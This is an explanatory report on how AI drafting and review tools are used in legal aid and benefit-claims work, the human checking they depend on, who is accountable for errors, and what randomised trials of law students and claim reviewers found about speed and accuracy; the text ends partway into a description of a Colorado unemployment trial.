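# Human review in AI legal-aid and claims tools, and who answers for the result

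## Legal aid, claims and the people responsible for them

Legal aid is free or subsidised legal help for people who cannot afford a lawyer. The organisations that provide it spend much of their time on claims, which are requests to a public agency or a court for a legal entitlement or remedy, such as a benefit, a debt judgment or asylum. Many of these organisations now use large language models for this work, as do law firms and some of the agencies that decide the claims. A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program trained on a vast body of text to produce new text on request. Usually a person is assigned to check the output, which raises the questions of whether that person catches the errors and who is responsible for any that remain.

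### The shortage of help and the spread of AI

The US Constitution gives people accused of a crime a right to a lawyer, but not people in civil court. The Legal Services Corporation (LSC), a nonprofit that Congress set up in 1974, is the largest funder of civil legal aid and supports 129 independent organisations. In 2026, a single person in most of the country qualifies for their help with an income of up to $19,950 a year. These organisations turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask for help, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed* (2026). In *The Justice Gap*, written for LSC, Slosar (2022) reports a better-known figure from a 2021 survey, that low-income Americans get no help or too little for 92% of their civil legal problems. For an organisation deciding whether to buy software, the 49% figure is more informative because it covers people who have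 already asked for help, while the 92% figure covers problems rather than applicants.

Legal aid may not get more money. LSC has $540 million for fiscal year 2026 and asked Congress for $2.14 billion for 2027, while the White House proposed ending its grants altogether. *How K&L Gates And NC Legal Aid Use AI To Share Legal Info* (Poggio, 2026) reported that Legal Aid of North Carolina at one point received over 300,000 hotline calls a year with fewer than 200 lawyers. That is more than 1,500 calls per lawyer. Legal aid in England is under similar pressure. The practice director of Duncan Lewis, the country's largest legal-aid firm, told Legal Futures, in *AI playing “vital role” in managing legal aid work*, that the firm had learned to look for savings everywhere because of cuts to public funding, and that AI was already saving its lawyers time.

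It is unclear how many legal-aid workers use AI. The figure usually quoted, 74%, comes from a survey of 112 people that Everlaw, a company that sells software for reviewing litigation documents, ran in May 2025 with the National Legal Aid & Defender Association (NLADA), the pro bono platform Paladin and the legal-technology blog LawSites. Everlaw's *The AI Advantage* shows that 40% of respondents used AI at least weekly and 28% used it only occasionally. The questionnaire, Everlaw's *Legal aid professionals*, was a short web form with a $10 donation to NLADA for each of the first 100 responses. It asked how often "you, personally" use AI, so the 74% includes anyone who uses ChatGPT twice a year to edit a grant application. In a marketing piece for Everlaw, *88% of Legal Aid Professionals See AI as Key*, Smith wrote that 74% of legal-aid *organisations* use AI, but the survey cannot support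 that claim because it asked about individual use.

Everlaw also claimed that legal aid was adopting AI at twice the rate of the wider profession, where it put adoption at 37%. Newer figures for the profession are much higher, so the comparison is out of date. LawSites' *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) covers a survey by another vendor, 8am, in which 69% of more than 1,300 legal professionals reported using generative AI in autumn 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) puts the share among Texas attorneys at 62%.

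A survey of New York's legal-services staff in early 2025 found much less use of AI, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Report and Recommendations on Artificial Intelligence and Access to Justice in 2025* (2026). Of 715 people, 206 replied. Most of them reported no active use in their workflows, and about 1% called AI "very" integrated into their work. The surveys' questions differed, and people who care about AI may be more likely to respond. Still, both results could hold if many staff use a chatbot occasionally but few organisations have built one into their casework. The 8am survey suggests something similar about law firms, since only 9% of respondents worked at one that actively enforces a written AI policy.

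### One claim from start to finish

In an invented example, a warehouse worker in the United States leaves her job after her employer moves her to the night shift. She applies for unemployment benefit, and the agency refuses, saying she quit without good cause. She has the refusal letter, a month of text messages in which she asked her supervisor to keep her on days, and a doctor's note advising her against night work. She asks a legal-aid organisation to appeal. A paralegal there, supervised by a lawyer, prepares the case with a tool that drafts from documents. Disputes of this kind are routine. The *Nevada UI FAQ* (2026), from Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), gives how or why someone left a job as its first example of a question that triggers a review.

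The case begins with intake, when the organisation records who the claimant is, what happened and, most importantly, when the agency mailed the letter. Appeal periods are short and vary by state. As of 2026, the Massachusetts Department of Unemployment Assistance's *Appeal an unemployment decision as a claimant* gives ten days from the mailing date, which can extend to 30 days if the claimant had a good reason for the delay. The Iowa Administrative Code's *Appeal of unemployment benefits contested case* (2026) also allows ten calendar days, and the Wyoming Department of Workforce Services' *Unemployment Insurance* allows 28. Intake also brings a heavy volume of calls, so organisations automate it early. By 2025, Legal Aid of North Carolina was testing a voice agent that takes initial calls around the clock in several languages.

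Next, the organisation decides whether she is eligible by checking her income against its limit and making a first judgement of whether the appeal has a real chance. Then someone has to gather the facts by reading the letter, the messages and the doctor's note, and by asking about things she has no reason to think important, such as whether she showed the note to her employer before she left.

An appeal can be simple to draft. In California, as of 2026, it "need not be formal", but the California Unemployment Insurance Appeals Board's *Appeal Process* requires it to be in writing and to include the claimant's details and the name and address of any representative. The argument for the hearing is harder to write. After drafting the appeal, the organisation files it with the supporting documents and any request for an interpreter.

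The decision can take several rounds. The federal Social Security Act requires every state to offer people whose claims it denies a "fair hearing before an impartial tribunal", according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Appeals*. Nearly all states add a second administrative appeal, and after that a claimant can go to court. In Nevada, the second-stage board decides on the evidence already submitted unless it orders more, and it must hear an appeal only where the first tribunal changed the agency's decision (Nevada Revised Statutes, *NRS 612.515 Appeal to Board of Review*, as of 2026). A worker who loses at both the agency and the hearing therefore has to ask the board to take her case at its discretion. Evidence left out at the start, such as a doctor's note, may never reach anyone who can reverse the refusal.

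### Tools for the claimant's lawyer and tools for the decision-maker

A Duncan Lewis solicitor who acts for claimants told Legal Futures that he removes the client's details from a Home Office decision letter, uploads the letter to an AI tool, and uses the summary to judge whether an immigration appeal is worth bringing. He draws on the summary when advising the client.

Nevada has an AI tool for the state agency that decides appeals of unemployment claims like the worker's. The agency holds appeal hearings by video and has them transcribed. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the software, which the state developed with Google, compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then sends a recommended decision to the referee, the state employee who hears the appeal. The referee verifies the findings and must sign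 off before the ruling takes effect. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026, when the agency was about to start using the tool, that claimants do not have to consent. The contract required a 90% success rate, and state workers judged which results were correct. At exactly that rate, one recommended decision in ten would be wrong, and the referee would have to catch the error.

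The time savings also depend on that check. Officials said the tool could produce a ruling in 5 minutes, compared with 10 minutes to several hours without it, but an agency spokesperson said human review can add 10 to 30 minutes. On those figures, the tool saves a lot of time in a complicated appeal but may save none in a simple one.

Judges in England and Wales have had Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot Chat, since April 2025, according to Sargeant's evidence review *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026). Sargeant also notes that one tax judge has disclosed using it to summarise the parties' documents while doing the evaluation himself.

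The two sides differ in what happens to an error that the first reader misses. An error in the lawyer's draft weakens the worker's case, but a referee with no stake in the draft still has to review it. An error in the referee's draft becomes part of the ruling once the referee signs it, and the worker has to appeal to undo it.

### How the tool produces a draft, and how the draft goes wrong

A language model on its own relies on patterns in its training text, which stops at some date and mixes statutes with forum posts. Retrieval gives it better sources that someone has chosen, such as the state's unemployment statute, past decisions, a practice manual and the worker's file. In a typical system, software cuts these documents into short passages and assigns each one a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. When the paralegal asks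 for an appeal on behalf of a claimant who left over a change of shift, the software converts the request into numbers in the same way, finds the few passages whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the model along with the request. The model then writes the draft a fragment of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of everything before it. The passages make an accurate draft more likely, but this last step does not check the draft against them.

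Of the four kinds of error that matter most in legal work, the most notorious is the fabricated citation, a reference to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. A model trained on many citations can produce a well-formed one for a decision that does not exist, and retrieval reduces this risk but does not remove it. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing fabricated citations. Sargeant reports 64 recorded UK cases of poor use of language models by May 2026. Some of them included fabricated references, and 37 of the 64 involved people without a lawyer. Fabricated citations are also the easiest of the four errors to catch, because anyone who looks up the reference will find nothing there.

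A misread document is harder to spot. For example, the draft might state that the worker asked for the night shift when her messages show her asking to get off it. The messages are real and the draft cites the right ones, so only a reviewer who opens them will notice the error.

Omissions are even worse, because they leave no sentence to check. The software may have failed to convert a phone photograph of the doctor's note into text, or it may have fetched only the top five passages when the crucial one ranked sixth. When Nevada's agency tested its tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes failed to draw on all the documents in the case and sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law. The agency's director told The Nevada Independent that his staff had fixed both faults.

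Outdated law, the last of the four, usually comes from the document collection. If the legislature changes the rule on good cause after someone has loaded a passage explaining it, the tool keeps retrieving the old text. Poggio reports that the developers of Legal Aid of North Carolina's chatbot, which uses retrieval to answer the public's legal questions, have to update its sources continuously.

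### Degrees of human control

The strictest arrangement is a human in the loop, in which no output takes effect until a person approves it. The worker's appeal goes out only after someone at the organisation reads and accepts it, and Nevada's draft ruling binds nobody until the referee signs it. The New York State Bar Association recommends mandatory human verification alongside retrieval, and advises organisations to begin with tools for staff, where review is already routine.

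A looser arrangement lets the system run while a person watches and can step in, which works only if that person notices a problem in time. For example, a member of staff could monitor an AI telephone intake agent and take over the call when the worker mentions that her letter is nine days old.

The loosest form of review is checking a sample of answers afterwards, such as fifty of last month's chatbot answers. It suits volumes too large for anyone to approve each answer, and it can expose a recurring fault, but it comes too late for people who have already acted on a wrong answer. The North Carolina chatbot is closer to this approach. Lawyers from the firm K&L Gates write questions that users might ask and compare the answers with the source material, but a tenant who asks a question gets a reply immediately, without a lawyer checking it first.

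The value of human approval depends on what the approver does, though in principle it looks like the safest form of review. Approvers may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong suggestion or miss what it failed to flag. A computer scientist who reviewed the contract and security documents for Nevada's tool worried that reviewers would trust its drafts too much. A state senator shared that worry, saying, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Nobody has good evidence on how often this happens in British legal settings. Sargeant found that policy and judicial guidance treat human oversight as the main safeguard, but that no evaluation of a tool in use in the UK had examined whether that oversight works.

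### Who answers for an error

Four parties are involved in the worker's draft. The builder made the tool, and may be two companies, the developer of the underlying model and the vendor that turned it into a legal product. The organisation chose the tool, set the rules for using it and took on the case. The supervising lawyer is professionally responsible for what the paralegal and the tool produce, whether or not that lawyer reviewed this draft. The client is the worker, who supplies the facts and bears the consequences of the result.

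Accountability means having to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, and it takes four forms. A professional regulator can discipline a lawyer, up to taking away the right to practise. A court can sanction anyone who misuses its process, for instance with a fine or an order to pay the other side's costs. Civil liability is a duty to compensate someone for a loss, normally after a lawsuit. A public authority can impose regulatory penalties for breaking rules such as those on data protection or consumer protection. Because professional discipline mostly doesn't apply to software companies, lawsuits and regulatory penalties are the greater risk for companies that build these tools.

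One error can engage several of these at once, each with its own test. Suppose the worker's case goes to court, and the lawyer files a brief that relies on a decision the model made up and nobody checked. The judge may fine the lawyer and refer the matter to the professional regulator, which can open its own case. If the worker lost her appeal because of the false citation, she may sue the organisation for the lost benefit. The organisation may in turn make a claim against the vendor if the vendor had promised that its tool checks every citation, and a consumer-protection authority could also examine that promise.

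## How drafting with a model changes speed and quality

The paralegal on the worker's case can write the argument for her hearing unaided or correct a model's draft. Several teams have compared the two methods in randomised trials, where chance decides who uses the tool. If participants chose for themselves, a difference in the results might only show that better or keener writers tend to use AI. The main weakness of these trials is that almost all the participants were law students.

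### The first trials

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports what the researchers describe as the first randomised trial of how a language model affects people's legal analysis. In the summer of 2023, they gave 60 students at the University of Minnesota Law School four tasks that junior lawyers often get. After several hours of training, the students did some tasks with GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and some without it. The researchers timed the work and graded it without knowing which answers involved AI.

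| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4 (4.0 scale) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit) | +0.17 | −24.1% |
| Contract | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Memo to a client | −0.07 | −11.8% |

The difference between a B and a B-plus on this scale is about 0.3 points, and even the contracts improved by less than that. The time savings were larger and more consistent. The client memo is probably the closest of the four tasks to the worker's hearing argument. GPT-4 saved the least time on the memo, and the memo grades fell slightly.

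On the tasks where GPT-4 helped most, the weakest students gained the most in quality, though fast and slow students saved roughly the same amount of time. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, found a similar pattern in law school exams. GPT-4 raised scores on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays, and its effect depended heavily on the student's initial ability.

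Choi and colleagues call their time savings "almost certainly" a lower bound, because lawyers would have specialised tools, more practice and better models than the students had. That is a fair argument about writing speed, but the trial timed one person producing one document. In a legal-aid office, a supervising lawyer may then have to read that document. If an AI draft takes longer to check than one a paralegal wrote unaided, the organisation saves less time than the trial measured.

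In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave 91 people already working in legal aid paid AI tools for up to two months. Participants mostly kept to uses they considered lower-risk, such as summarising documents, preliminary research, first drafts, and translating legal language into plain English or English into other languages. At the end, 90% reported higher productivity and 75% said they intended to keep using the tools.

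The 90% figure is weak evidence that the tools saved time. Everyone in the study had them, so there was no comparison group. A lawyer who reports getting more done is comparing the past two months with a guess about how they would have gone without the tools, and she may not count the time a colleague spent correcting her drafts. The figure also doesn't show how much time people saved, since someone who saved five minutes a week counts the same as someone who saved a day.

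It is unclear how well people can judge which tasks a model helps them with most. The students in the GPT-4 trial identified these tasks correctly before they knew their grades. But GIPA's *The evidence underneath* (2026), a digest of research on AI in education, describes a later result in which users rated AI equally helpful on six legal tasks, although the measured benefit varied widely and was zero on one.

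Chien and Kim randomly assigned some participants to receive a "concierge" service along with the tools, with office hours, individual assistance and examples of how their peers were using them. These participants had significantly better outcomes on a range of measures than those who got the tools alone. LSC's *Results from the First Field Study of AI for Legal Aid* explains that the trial tested whether the way an organisation introduces AI affects uptake and user experience. It could not test whether AI improves legal work. For an organisation that has already decided to buy a tool, though, the result is a good reason to budget for staff support as well as licences. At the start of the study, women were much less likely than men to use or value the tools, but by the end the researchers found no statistical difference between the two groups.

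### Retrieval and reasoning models

GPT-4 in 2023 answered from its training alone. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two newer kinds of tool. Vincent AI, from the legal-research company vLex, retrieves legal sources and supplies ready-made prompts. OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model, which spends extra computation working through a problem before answering. The participants were 127 students from the law schools of Minnesota and Michigan. The trial compared their work on six assignments with Vincent AI, with o1-preview and without AI.

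LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the results by tool, from the working paper of March 2025:

| Compared with no AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Higher quality, where the tool helped | 8% to 15% | about 10% to 28% |
| Less time, on five of six assignments | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
| Higher productivity | about 38% to 115% | 34% to 140% |
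| Fabrications, all assignments together | 3 | 11 |

The published version reports significant productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six assignments. The largest cut in time was 37%, which by itself would raise output per hour by about 59%, so the productivity measure must include quality as well as speed. The gains therefore don't convert directly into staff hours, and an organisation that takes "140% more productive" to mean that the work needs less than half the hours will hire too few people.

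Quality rose on four of the six assignments. Productivity gains were especially strong for writing persuasive letters and analysing a complaint, which both resemble legal-aid work. Neither tool improved quality on the one transactional assignment, a non-disclosure agreement.

Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. With o1-preview, the legal analysis also went deeper on three assignments. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, and the only clear gain came when students using o1-preview had to work from a single document they were given. A draft can therefore read much better without being more correct, and a supervising lawyer who takes polish as a sign of care may not check it closely enough.

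Fabrications were few with either tool, totaling 3 and 11 in a trial with 127 students and six assignments. *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports in its working-paper abstract that students without AI fabricated about as often as those using Vincent AI, so a tool's error rate should be compared with the human rate rather than with zero. With such small totals, the size of the gap between the tools is uncertain, but its direction is what one would expect if retrieval gives a model real sources to cite.

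Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial. OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access to their tools but no money.

### Working without the tool afterwards

A representative who drafts with AI still has to argue the case at the hearing, where a referee may ask about something not in the draft. A representative who relied on the model for the reading may not know the case well enough to answer. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz tested a version of this concern in autumn 2025 with about 100 second- and third-year students at Minnesota. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, published in April 2026, reported the results.

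Each student did four tasks about one unfamiliar area of property law. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author commented on a draft of the paper, sets out the sequence:

1. In synthesis, students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources and write a memo on the rule they established. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and half had no AI.
2. In comprehension, everyone answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
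3. In application, everyone had up to 60 minutes to write a second memo applying the rule to a client's situation, again without AI.
4. In revision, everyone had 20 minutes to improve the second memo with Gemini.

The researchers told the first group to upload the sources, ask for a synthesis, check it against the originals and ask follow-up questions. Students who did this wrote memos that scored 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, the law school's own account of the study. They took about 61 minutes on average, roughly 12% less than the 69 minutes the others took. In the 2023 trial, GPT-4 saved more time than that on three of the four tasks but barely changed the quality.

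A commenter on *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, objected that 75 minutes was too short for the unaided group to absorb the material, so the study compared AI with rushed reading. A co-author replied that the sources ran to under 5,000 words, that pre-testing had shown the limit to be adequate, and that the unaided group's average of 69 minutes was inconsistent with too little time. I think that average suggests the opposite, because it was so close to the limit that many students must have nearly run out of time, and some probably had to stop before they were satisfied. The trial may therefore overstate the gain in quality and understate the time saved. The co-author also pointed out that lawyers are often rushed. Legal-aid staff are too, so the result may still describe their working conditions fairly well.

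The AI group did better than the other group after it lost the tool, although the researchers had predicted it would do worse. GIPA reports a 24% advantage for the AI group on the application memo. The two groups scored about the same on the multiple-choice questions, averaging 3.88 and 3.86 out of six.

There are two ways to explain this. Schwarcz said on the American Arbitration Association podcast episode *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that AI had helped students understand the rules better, and that they carried this understanding into the next task. The simpler explanation is that the AI group had better notes, because students could consult their first memo while writing the second, and the AI group had written its first memo with Gemini's help. Once the researchers accounted for the quality of the first memo, having used AI made no further difference to the second, which fits both explanations.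 The groups tied on the closed-book questions, which favours the notes explanation, although six questions can measure understanding only roughly.

Either explanation is encouraging for the worker's hearing, because her representative can bring notes. But a supervising lawyer can't learn from either one what happens to a paralegal who works this way for three years. Schwarcz said he still regards the loss of long-term skills as a big risk and knows of no data on it.

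In the revision task, weaker memos improved but stronger ones got worse. On GIPA's figures, the lowest scorer gained about 2 points and the highest lost about 8. Schwarcz guesses that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted edits that blurred their meaning, which is easy to miss in one's own writing. This part of the trial is weaker than the rest because everyone used AI, so nobody knows how the same memos would have fared after 20 minutes of unaided revision. Regression to the mean also likely explains some of the pattern, since a memo that scored very high partly by luck will tend to score lower the next time, regardless of how it is revised.

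Even so, the risk is easy to avoid. A supervising lawyer who has a strong argument ready late in the day can file it without asking a model to polish it. In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz similarly recommended using AI for narrow, well-defined parts of a project, only where the user can assess its reasoning, and sparingly when tired or short of time.

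### Practising lawyers and current models

There is little evidence from practising lawyers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reviews earlier trials of people using AI for legal tasks and describes only one with practising lawyers. In that trial, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave four software-licensing lawyers a model built to check whether datasets' licences permit a given use. The lawyers saved substantial time, but the researchers did not measure the change in accuracy. Trials in Los Angeles and Colorado involved reviewing claims rather than drafting them.

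Experience could change the results in either direction. An experienced benefits lawyer will spot a wrong rule faster than a student, which should make review quicker and safer. But she also drafts faster and better unaided, so the tool would save her less time and, if the revision result holds, could do more harm to the quality of her work. Weaker students gained more, which suggests that new paralegals and volunteers would benefit most, but they are also the least able to tell when a draft is wrong.

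The form of the help matters too. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues had 206 law students work on legal complaints with AI-generated summaries or AI-generated highlighting. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This may be because highlighting keeps people reading the original document. A paralegal going through a month of the worker's text messages may get more use from a tool that marks the relevant ones than from one that summarizes them.

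Newer models have surpassed every model in these trials. GPT-4 dates from 2023, o1-preview and the tested version of Vincent AI date from 2024, and Google had replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro before the Minnesota results came out. Current models probably write better first drafts, but an organisation cannot learn from these trials how much better the drafts would be on a benefits appeal with a real file. The count of 11 fabrications is also weak evidence of the error rate of a tool on sale today.

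The findings about people may last longer, as Midwest Frontier AI argues, because they concern how users respond to a draft. I would still be careful with them. If a newer model makes fewer mistakes, a reviewer has less to fix but also less reason to expect a mistake, and may be less likely to notice one. A better model does not make the reviewer read faster, so review will probably take up a growing share of the time the work still takes.

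### The net saving on one letter

An organisation can work out for itself whether a tool saves time. For one document:

**net saving = time without the tool − (prompting time + review time + expected cost of repair)**

Prompting time includes collecting the documents, removing confidential details where necessary, and asking again if the first draft doesn't address the request. Review time is the total time everyone spends checking the draft. Expected repair time is the chance that a draft needs fixing multiplied by the time the fix takes. If one draft in ten needs an hour of fixing, repair adds an average of six minutes per draft.

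The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Demand Letter AI* (2025) gives estimates for the formula, though nobody has measured them in use. A student team worked with the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, in California, on letters asking landlords to make an exception for a tenant with a disability, such as allowing a service dog in a building that bans pets. They built a prototype chatbot that interviews the tenant and drafts the letter for a lawyer to approve. The team estimated that a lawyer takes two to three hours to write a letter by hand and would take about 15 minutes to review an AI draft, and that the tool would save 1.5 to 2.5 hours of staff time per client overall.

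Subtracting only review time gives 1.75 to 2.75 hours, so the team's overall figure leaves about 15 minutes for everything else. In the table, those minutes are an allowance for prompting and repair.

| Minutes per letter (estimates) | Two-hour letter | Three-hour letter |
|---|---|---|
| Time by hand | 120 | 180 |
| Review | 15 | 15 |
| Allowance for prompting and repair | 15 | 15 |
| Net saving | 90 | 150 |
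| Extra review that would erase the saving | 90 | 150 |
| Total review at that point | 105 | 165 |

The saving on a two-hour letter would disappear only if review took seven times as long as the team expected, or eleven times as long for a three-hour letter. These letters suit a model because they follow a standard form and cite the same few laws. The society's lawyers judged the prototype's drafts 80% to 90% ready to send. But the drafts came from simulated interviews, some with law students playing the clients, and the society had not put the tool into use.

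The estimate also implies a far larger saving than the trials measured. It implies that a model saves 75% to 83% of the time, while the largest saving in the Vincent AI and o1-preview trial was 37% and the smallest significant one was 12%. At those trial rates, using a model would save 14 to 44 minutes on a two-hour letter and 22 to 67 minutes on a three-hour letter. The trials' times include prompting and whatever checking the students chose to do, but not a second person's review. If a supervising lawyer spent 15 minutes more reviewing the AI draft than one a paralegal wrote alone, the saving on a two-hour letter would range from nothing to about half an hour.

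A short document leaves even less time to save. If the worker's notice of appeal takes 20 minutes to write by hand, spending five minutes on prompting and 15 on review saves no time. The referee's review can likewise cancel out the time saved on a simple appeal in Nevada.

Repair is the hardest term to estimate, because it includes errors that nobody catches before filing. Suppose the worker's hearing argument takes two hours to draft by hand and the tool saves 90 minutes, but an omission such as the missing doctor's note leads to 20 hours of work on a second appeal. If that happens in one case in a hundred, it adds an average of 12 minutes per case, and the tool is still well worth using. At about one case in 13, the extra work cancels the saving. This calculation in staff minutes leaves out the benefit the worker goes without in the meantime.

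The drafting time without the tool also needs checking, because it may not be a lawyer's time. San Bernardino's lawyers sometimes gave tenants a template and asked them to write their own letters, and some letters went out without a thorough review. For those tenants, the tool would add about 15 minutes to the lawyer's work but produce a better letter.

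## Two trials of AI-assisted claims review

After someone files a claim, a court or agency has to review it and decide whether it meets the law's requirements. Two research teams at Stanford tested AI tools for this review in randomised trials and published the results in 2026. Law students who reviewed debt cases from Los Angeles were faster and more accurate with a tool. Colorado officials working on unemployment claims liked their tool, but it saved them no measurable time and did not improve their work on average.

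### Default judgments in Los Angeles

When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can rule for the creditor without a trial, which is called a default judgment. The creditor may then be able to take part of the debtor's wages. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. Many of the plaintiffs are debt buyers, which buy unpaid debts from lenders and collect them. California's Civil Code sets out what a debt buyer must prove to win by default, but when the defendant doesn't respond, only court staff are likely to notice if any of that proof is missing.

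The court sends up to 30,000 of these requests a year to staff for manual review. Based on the weekly caseload and available lawyer hours, the researchers estimate that a research attorney (a lawyer who checks cases for the judges) spends about four minutes on each. A file averages 55 pages, and the attorney has to verify more than a dozen requirements.

To find out how many errors get through, the team audited 188 debt-buyer cases filed in 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted default judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented judgment, such as a late filing or missing essential evidence. In 10% the judgment should have been smaller, and in 32% the plaintiff should have had to amend its papers first. If 4% of 30,000 requests had a major defect and the court granted them all, it would wrongly enter 1,200 judgments a year. This estimate is rough because the 4% represents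 only seven or eight cases.

The 10% figure is less settled than the others. In an earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 100 granted cases and found only four that called for a smaller judgment. The shares in the other two groups were close to those in the later version.

The answer key for the audit also came from law students. A lawyer on the team trained research assistants, and three of them checked each case separately, spending an average of 14 minutes on it. The majority view on each requirement counted as the correct answer. Before that vote, the assistants agreed with one another between 88% and 100% of the time, depending on the requirement. Some of the "correct" answers are therefore probably wrong, but each is based on three separate reviews, which were on average more than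 three times as long as the court had time for.

### How the Default Assistant checks a filing

The team worked with the court's judges and research attorneys to build a tool called the Default Assistant. It covers the seven requirements that the court was checking in these cases as of September 2025, and works through a file in five steps:

1. Software converts the PDFs, some of which are scanned images, into text. It keeps tables intact and stores each page separately for retrieval.
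2. The tool splits each requirement into parts. For the time limit, it asks whether the complaint gives a date of last payment, whether a sworn declaration supports that date, and whether the plaintiff sued within four years of it.
3. For each part, the tool retrieves the four or ten most relevant pages, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picks out the quotations and tables that bear on the question.
4. The software searches the filing for each quotation. If it finds a match, it substitutes the filing's exact words for the model's version. If it finds none, it discards the quotation.
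5. The model then writes a recommendation of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the quotations that survived. If any part fails, the whole requirement fails.

The reviewer can click on a citation and see the passage in the original PDF, then make the decision.

The Default Assistant finds supporting sources before it writes an answer, while many tools do so afterwards, so a quotation that does not exist should never reach the reviewer. The model can still misread a real quotation or choose the wrong one. If retrieval misses the page that proves a requirement, the tool should recommend "Not Satisfied", a false alarm that the reviewer must clear. Missing a page that contradicts the evidence is more dangerous. If one declaration puts the last payment three years before the lawsuit and another puts it five years before, the tool could miss the second, cite the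 first accurately, and recommend approval. The researchers found that retrieval rarely failed on the 20 cases they used for development.

They also tested the tool for bias by replacing defendants' names in 155 cases with names that people associate with different races and genders. The tool's accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between any two groups. The test changed only names, so addresses or spending patterns could still influence a recommendation.

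### What the students gained

The trial randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the tool. All first received 80 minutes of training, which a research attorney from the court had helped design. They then worked in separate rooms on 12 randomly assigned cases each, on websites that differed only in whether they showed the tool's recommendations and citations. Students had up to ten minutes per case, and the website marked anything unanswered by then as satisfied.

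The results cover 204 reviews in each group, or 408 in total. Sixty-six students with 12 cases each would have produced 792 reviews, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement. They got about 6% of requirements wrong, compared with about 12% without it. They also spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement, or about a minute and a half less per case of seven requirements.

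| Requirement | Student alone | Tool alone | Student with tool | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and lawsuit within four years | 78% | 87% | 88%* | 34%* |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95%* | 30%* |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92%* | 31%* |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
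| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30%* |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24%* |

The percentages in the middle columns are accuracy, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from students working alone.

The earlier version of the paper analysed slightly more reviews and gave nearly the same overall results, with a 4.9-point gain in accuracy and an identical time saving. The time saved on the record of ownership was significant in the earlier analysis but not in the later one.

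The tool clearly helped the students, but it is much less clear that their review improved on the tool's own results. Students using the tool were more accurate than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three points, and the difference is not statistically significant. The tool alone was more accurate on the seventh, whether the request matched the complaint. Averaged over all seven, student review added about one point of accuracy. A court has other reasons to keep a person in charge of the decision, but an organisation that relies on human review to catch a tool's errors should consider how little it added here.

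The students caught most of the tool's mistakes, but they also followed some of its wrong advice on cases that unaided students got right. This happened in only a few cases per requirement, and the students gained more from accepting good advice than they lost from accepting bad advice. Still, it happened across the requirements, even though the team had included citations to make checking easy.

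Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. Students without the tool often rejected filings that were in order because they missed evidence that the tool cited. Fewer false alarms save the court and the plaintiff work, but don't help a debtor facing a judgment that the court should refuse. There is little evidence on whether the tool helps such debtors, because only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a major defect. Students caught eight of them without the tool and nine with it. The difference was larger for errors that should have reduced the judgment, where students caught 17 of 18 with the tool and 11 without it. But students reviewed some cases more than once, and the researchers warn that this improvement comes from only one or two cases.

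The court's own staff might gain more or less from the tool than the students did. They have months of experience, which the students lacked, so they may have less to learn from it. They also have far less time. With a four-minute limit, unaided reviewers might miss more defects, which would make the tool's help with accuracy more valuable, but there would be less time to save. Students with the tool averaged a little over four minutes per case on the seven requirements, about what the court's attorneys spend now.

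### Follow-up questions in Colorado

The Colorado trial concerned an earlier stage of a claim like the warehouse worker's, before the agency has refused anything. A person applies for unemployment benefit and explains why they left their job. The agency asks the employer for its account, and an adjudicator, the official who makes the first decision, compares the two. If the accounts conflict or leave something out, the adjudicator sends written questions to one side or both. In the warehouse worker's case, the adjudicator might ask whether she had a medical reason for avoiding night work. The exchange can take weeks, and poor questions can lead to another round.

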